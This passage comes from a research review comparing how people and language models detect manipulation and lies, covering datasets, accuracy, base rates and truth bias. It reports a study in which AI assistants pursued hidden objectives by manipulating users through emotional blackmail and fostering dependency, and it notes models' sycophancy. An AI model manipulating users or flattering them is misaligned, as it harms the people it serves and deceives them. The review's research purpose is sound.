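| Always "manipulative" | 605 | 0 | 271 | 0 | 69.1% |

When asked directly, GPT-4 was less accurate than a program that always gives the same answer. With the summaries, it caught 57 more manipulative dialogues but also raised 14 more false alarms. Part of the change is that GPT-4 labeled dialogues manipulative more readily. But *d′* also rose from 0.87 to 1.03, so GPT-4 seems to have become slightly better at telling the two kinds of dialogue apart. This version of GPT-4 was from November 2023, and a newer model might gain more from the summaries or not need them.

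Ma and colleagues also checked whether the summaries of 50 manipulative dialogues correctly identified who was manipulating whom, and 82% did. The two people who supplied the correct answers had initially agreed on only 74% of the dialogues.

A similar method gave mixed results on courtroom dialogues. In *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) collected 1,063 dialogues, some from staged television shows. A small model, Mistral 7B, was 66.7% accurate when given only intent summaries, and equally accurate when given the dialogue and five labelled examples instead. A larger system, which combined the summaries with several specially trained copies of Mistral, reached 73.1%. The gain amounts to about ten dialogues in the test set and may come from the extra training.

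### Scoring well by flagging rudeness

MentalManip's 11 techniques include intimidation, displays of anger, accusation and belittling remarks. These four are largely overt, so a detector could score well on dialogues that contain them without recognising any concealed aims.

Suppose a program checks 100 dialogues and flags each one in which someone is rude. In this made-up example, 70 of the dialogues are manipulative, about the same share as in MentalManip.

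| Type of dialogue | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, rude | 50 | 0 |
| Manipulative, polite | 0 | 20 |
| Not manipulative, rude | 6 | 0 |
| Not manipulative, polite | 0 | 24 |

The program classifies 74 dialogues correctly, so it would be slightly more accurate than GPT-4 with intent summaries. But it misses every polite manipulator, including the neighbour with her undisclosed $100, even though its 71% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate look respectable.

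Rudeness probably doesn't explain all of the results on MentalManip. Wang and colleagues found that training models on existing collections of toxic speech didn't improve their detection of manipulation. An emotion classifier also found a similar mix of emotions in manipulative and other dialogues, with joy and anger the most common in both. Still, researchers would have to score the polite dialogues separately to learn how much a model relies on rudeness, because overall accuracy doesn't measure this.

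### Labels are opinions

Newer collections use more natural speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) draws on reality shows because films follow tropes that may not reflect everyday conversation. Its conversations involve several people, and the set is balanced between manipulative and non-manipulative conversations, so a model can no longer score well by always giving the same answer. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) describes 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including interviews and group discussions, with the hesitations and interruptions of real speech.

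More natural speech doesn't reveal what the speakers wanted. Three students labelled each MentalManip dialogue by reading what the characters said, so a unanimous label of "manipulative" shows only that the dialogue looked manipulative to them. Like anyone reading a transcript, they couldn't detect a motive that didn't show in the words. A model that matched their labels perfectly would reproduce their impressions, including any mistakes.

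These impressions also vary from person to person. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people rated 300 transcripts of AI agents trying to influence each other. Pairs of raters gave the same yes-or-no answer 68% of the time, but their kappa was only .27, which implies that they would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance. The raters also rejected around a third of the findings that an automatic scorer had labelled as manipulation. In the courtroom dialogues, agreement was higher on whether there was manipulation (kappa = .68) than on which technique was used (.41 on a similar scale).

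*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) instead uses a group of GPT agents to label manipulated information, and they must support each label with source evidence. People then labelled 100 samples independently as a check. Evidence about what a speaker left out is more reliable than an impression of the conversation, although it doesn't show why the speaker left it out. A GPT model tested on these labels might also score well partly because it has similar tendencies to the agents that produced them.

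Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the aim themselves. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants objectives that their users couldn't see. They mainly studied the assistants, but GPT-4o played the user, which made it a listener. An AI judge scored the assistant's manipulation and the user's resistance. Higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance scores, with a correlation of −.89. Resistance was lowest with emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency, while obfuscation had no clear link to it.

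These results are hard to interpret as evidence of GPT-4o's vigilance. The same judge supplied both scores, and GPT-4o was playing people with assigned personalities and weaknesses, so it may have given in because the role called for it. A cleaner test would reuse transcripts from experiments such as Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment. Researchers know which chatbots were instructed to promote sponsored books, and could ask a model to distinguish them from the chatbots that weren't.

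### Suspecting honest users

Deployed models have followed harmful instructions from users who presented the work as legitimate. Wu and colleagues regard this as a lack of vigilance about motives. Making models more suspicious could remedy this, but they will then also suspect honest users more often.

Ma and colleagues consider misses far more serious than false alarms because they want to identify early the people who need mental-health support. They call the real-world impact of the extra false alarms minimal. That might be true if most conversations were manipulative, as in their test set, but most ordinary conversations are not. If 10 of 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the rates from their experiment imply that GPT-4 with intent summaries would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 402 of the other 990, so fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be manipulative.

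If acting correctly costs nothing, acting on a suspicion is worthwhile when

probability of manipulation > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

At just under 2%, a miss would have to be about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true if the conversation might help someone find a partner who has fled from him, but it is hard to believe when the request is for help with a sales email.

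The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. If it refuses, an honest user loses the help she needed and may feel accused. For example, a tenant might draft an angry letter because her landlord hasn't repaired the heating for a month. If the draft accuses him, tries to shame him and threatens legal action, a detector that had learned to associate such language with manipulation would probably flag it, even though she hides nothing about what she wants.

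The assistant could instead ask what the letter is for. Answering would take the tenant a few seconds, a much smaller burden than a refusal. But a user with a concealed aim can give a cover story, and the assistant then has to decide whether to believe it.

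## Judging honesty without face, voice or shared history

A chatbot that asks a user why she wants something usually has only her written answer to go on, whereas people judging a neighbour's honesty can also use her face, her voice and what they know of her past. People judge honesty only slightly worse when they can't see or hear a speaker, but probably much worse when they can't check what she tells them. The research therefore only partly supports the idea that language models must be worse judges of honesty because they lack this information.

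### What people lose when they only read

Bond and DePaulo compared judges who watched silent video, listened to a recording or had both. The table gives the averages across studies.

| What judges had | Correct verdicts | Statements judged honest |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 59% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56% |

Adding video to sound raised judges' accuracy by one percentage point, and experiments that directly compared sound alone with video and sound found no reliable difference. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who could hear the speaker, but far fewer experiments included transcripts, so a small advantage from hearing the speaker may have gone undetected. Judges also believed fewer statements when they read transcripts than when they watched video with sound.

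Talking to the speaker doesn't seem to help much either. In 11 studies that compared conversation partners with outside observers, the partners were not reliably better at detecting lies. The expert interviewers in Levine's cheating experiments did far better, but they knew exactly what to ask.

### How people discover lies in daily life

Judges in these experiments have to decide on the spot. Park and colleagues (2002) studied lie detection outside the laboratory by asking students to recall a lie they had discovered and how they found out. Most had learned the truth later, from other people or physical evidence, rather than from how the liar behaved at the time. For example, a friend who said he was ill on Saturday might appear in photographs of a party that day.

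The study included only lies that were discovered, so it can't show how many never are. People may also forget the times when someone's manner first made them suspicious. Still, the study suggests that being able to check what they are told helps people most in detecting lies in daily life.

This makes comparisons between people and models harder to interpret. When both judge the same transcript, neither can ask a mutual friend or wait for more evidence, so the people lose their main advantage. A model that matches them in such a test could still be far worse than a person who has time to ask around.

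### The same statements judged by people and models

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from early chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People were 50% to 53% accurate and judged 59% to 64% of the statements honest. The models judged 67% to 99% of the statements honest, depending on the question. When nobody asked about honesty, GPT-4 didn't raise the possibility of deception.

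Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake. They worded the question three ways, which gave 4,800 verdicts. Their main comparison was between a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same company. The table averages results across the three wordings, and the *d′* values are calculated from the published rates.

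| Model | Judged honest | Genuine reviews believed | Fake reviews caught | Accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 55% | 74% | 65% | 70% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 98% | 16% | 57% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 45% | 59% | 69% | 64% | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 76% | 42% | 59% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79% | 85% | 28% | 57% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 58% | 47% | 52% | 0.1 |

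On average, the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews honest and the other models 71%. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces truth bias but leaves it above the human level. Neither conclusion is secure, because DeepSeek's reasoning model judged many more reviews honest than its ordinary one did, and 59% is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people.

The accuracy column is also misleading. o3 has much higher accuracy than GPT-4.1, although their sensitivity is about the same. GPT-4.1 needed far more evidence before it called a review fake, which lowered its accuracy by 12 points when half the reviews were fake. If only one review in ten were fake, GPT-4.1 would be right 90% of the time and o3 73%. GPT-4.1's *d′* is a rough estimate because the model misjudged only one to three of the 100 genuine reviews under each wording. In the other two pairs,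 the reasoning model was more sensitive, although Haiku is also a smaller model than Sonnet.

Five of the six models had a higher *d′* than the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo estimated for people. This doesn't show that the models are better at detecting lies in general, because fake hotel reviews are one narrow kind of lie. The collection of reviews has also been public since 2011, so it may have been in the models' training data. Barkett and colleagues believe that any effect of this is negligible, but they didn't test it.

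### Adding sound and pictures

If models were missing something important in faces and voices, recordings should help them. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, judged recordings of people. They varied the medium, subject and length of the recordings, the share of lies, and the character the model had to play.

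The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings towards friends, and it judged 71.7% of those statements honest. When people denied cheating in an interrogation, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* that, in one of the studies, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its overall accuracy would be about 53%, similar to people's.

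The model did worse than chance on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy. Cohen, in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, puts its accuracy on the longer interviews at 42.7%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers made lies as rare as they are in real life. The base rate explains this drop better than Cohen's interpretation that the lies had become harder to spot, because a judge who suspects nearly everyone will usually be wrong when most people are honest.

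*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) tested the effect of images more directly by giving GPT-4o-mini transcripts of group conversations with or without video frames. Asking the model to describe the speaker's body language before answering raised its overall score on one dataset by 2.7 points, but every form of visual input made it worse at telling truths from lies. Its descriptions of faces and posture were accurate, but because demeanour contains few reliable cues, they may have given the model more misleading information.

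Training on speech might help a model detect deception even when it has only text to judge. In *Yeah Right!* (2025), a model trained on both speech and text recognised deceptive communication in writing better than a text-only model did. But the company behind the speech model hasn't published the model's design or training data, so the difference could have another cause.

### What instructions change

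The most recent comparison, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), tested four models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models received the principles of one of seven theories of deception and judged 700 statements, half of them true. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court trials and two sets of interviews about cheating. In half of the runs, the models also received relevant passages from the theory's main publications, chosen by the theorists where possible.

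The passages made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy but a very large effect on trust. The table shows the theories that made the models least and most trusting, along with the average for all seven.

| Theory in the instructions | What it leads a judge to expect | Statements judged honest |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | Liars avoid details that someone could check | 32% |
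| All seven, on average | | 58% |
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest | 88% |

Accuracy ranged from 51% with interpersonal deception theory to 59% with a theory based on details and complications. So the theories mainly shaped what the models assumed when the text contained little evidence. The 58% average doesn't measure how trusting these models are by default, because every prompt contained a theory.

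On one set of cheating interviews, models using interpersonal deception theory were right only about 30% of the time. Bias alone can't explain this when honest and deceptive interviews are equally common, because always giving the same answer would score 50%. The models were apparently treating signs of honesty as signs of lying. However, the study's 39,200 verdicts cover only 700 statements, so a few unusual interviews could have had a large effect.

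Assigning the model a character had less effect than assigning it a theory. Markowitz and Levine report that in the 12 earlier studies, playing an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to the model's accuracy or bias. Cohen reports that the characters did change how suspicious the model was, but the researchers' own account is the better source.

### Models trained on labelled lies

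Miah and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that models detected lies more accurately when the prompt included examples labelled as lies or truths. Even so, their models did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends, though they reached nearly 80% accuracy on statements from real trials.

Programs trained on larger sets of labelled statements can do better. Loconte and colleagues cite a language model that correctly classified 72% of statements from trial hearings. These gains often shrink when a program has to judge statements about a different subject. A program trained on hotel reviews might learn that people who invent a stay rarely mention the size of the bathroom, which wouldn't help it judge an account of a car accident.

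Training also depends on clear examples of lies, but many lies are small changes to a true story. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) addresses this problem. Detecting such lies is still easier than detecting a concealed aim, because a neighbour who leaves out her bonus need not change anything in her story.

A more accurate program doesn't necessarily help the person using it. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, a program was 69% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts. In their own experiment, 373 people judged accounts of events such as surgery and car accidents with help from a made-up AI system that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the more accurate system more closely. But the more confident the system was, the further they departed from its verdict, especially when it classified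 an account as a lie. They may have overrated their own judgement or been reluctant to call a stranger a liar.

### What memory, search and identity checks could add

Knowing a speaker helps people judge honesty slightly better. In 21 comparisons that Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges with some previous exposure to a speaker were 55.9% accurate and judges without it were 52.3% accurate. "Exposure" often meant having watched a few earlier statements, so these studies are weak evidence about how well friends judge each other. They also suggest that people give familiar speakers more benefit of the doubt.

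A chatbot that remembers past conversations could detect that a user's story has changed since last month. But most of what it remembers about her is what she chose to tell it. If she has been pleasant and consistent for months, memory could make the chatbot more trusting without giving it any independent evidence of her honesty.

Web search comes closer to the way Park and colleagues' students found out about lies. A model that reads the neighbour's message about her credit card could look up the bank's website and find that it pays $100 for referrals. It might also detect a referral code in her link. Search would be much less useful for checking private facts, such as whether a tenant's heating has been broken for a month. The search results may also come from someone with an interest in the answer. None of the studies of models judging lies described here gave the model a search tool,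 so how much it would help is unknown.

Giving a chatbot time to judge a claim is harder. People often discover a lie because new information turns up, but a chatbot usually answers within seconds and may never learn what happened afterward. Memory would let it reconsider a claim if the user came back. Before an action that can't be undone, such as sending money, an assistant could wait until someone had confirmed the claim. Park and colleagues' findings are a reason to expect delays to help, but a delay is only useful if somebody checks the claim in the meantime.

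Proof of identity can expose a false claim about who someone is, but it can't establish why they want information. If a user says she is a nurse to get information about drug doses, a check with her employer could show whether she is one, but even a real nurse may have a bad reason for asking. People who have given their real names also have more to lose if they are caught, which could deter some from lying, but the experiments on models don't test this.

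### Why do models believe so much?

Not seeing faces or hearing voices is a poor explanation for truth bias. People who read transcripts are more suspicious than people who watch and listen. Even with recordings, Gemini 1.5 Flash classified most people who talked about their friends as honest and most who denied cheating as dishonest.

The wording of the question strongly affects how often models judge a statement honest. When Markowitz and Hancock asked neutrally, their models together judged 99% of statements honest and caught 1% of the lies, according to Barkett and colleagues' breakdown. When they told the models that half the statements were lies, the models judged 67% honest and caught 45% of the lies. Accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, but *d′* rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6, so nearly all of the change in the models' judgments came from a lower threshold for suspicion.

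Newer models respond differently to the wording of the question. When the question mentioned that a review might be deceptive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 81% of the fakes, up from 53% with a neutral question, but correctly classified only 39% of the genuine reviews, down from 86%. The same change barely affected GPT-4.1. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 7% of fakes with the neutral question, 8% when the question mentioned deception, and 32% when told that half the reviews were fake.

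Wording therefore explains much of the variation within a model, but not why models differ so much on the same question. Markowitz and Hancock suggest that models pick up truth bias from the human writing they learn from, which could explain why it is common. But models that learn from broadly similar text ranged from 45% to 91% in Barkett and colleagues' tests, so something else must matter too, perhaps the later stages of training.

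Barkett and colleagues suspect that training makes some models too agreeable. Earlier research gives this some support, as people who rate answers during training sometimes prefer flattering answers to accurate ones. Barkett and colleagues' own evidence is that models such as GPT-4.1 do well on genuine reviews and badly on fake ones. But any judge reluctant to call reviews fake, for whatever reason, will show the same pattern. It also isn't clear whom the model would be agreeing with, since the person asking hadn't said whether they believed the review.

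A lack of context may also matter. Readers of a stranger's hotel review have no hint of why the writer might lie, while someone interrogated about cheating has an obvious reason to. Gemini's opposite biases in the two settings fit this explanation, although the recordings differed in many other ways. Cohen reports that when the researchers added background information, the model sometimes became more suspicious and sometimes more trusting, but rarely more accurate.

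Researchers could fairly easily separate agreeableness from the other explanations for a model's trust. They could give a model each review three times, with the user saying she believes it, saying she doubts it, or giving no opinion. An agreeable model's verdicts should follow the user's opinion. If the verdicts stayed the same and the model still believed nearly every review, its trust would need another explanation.
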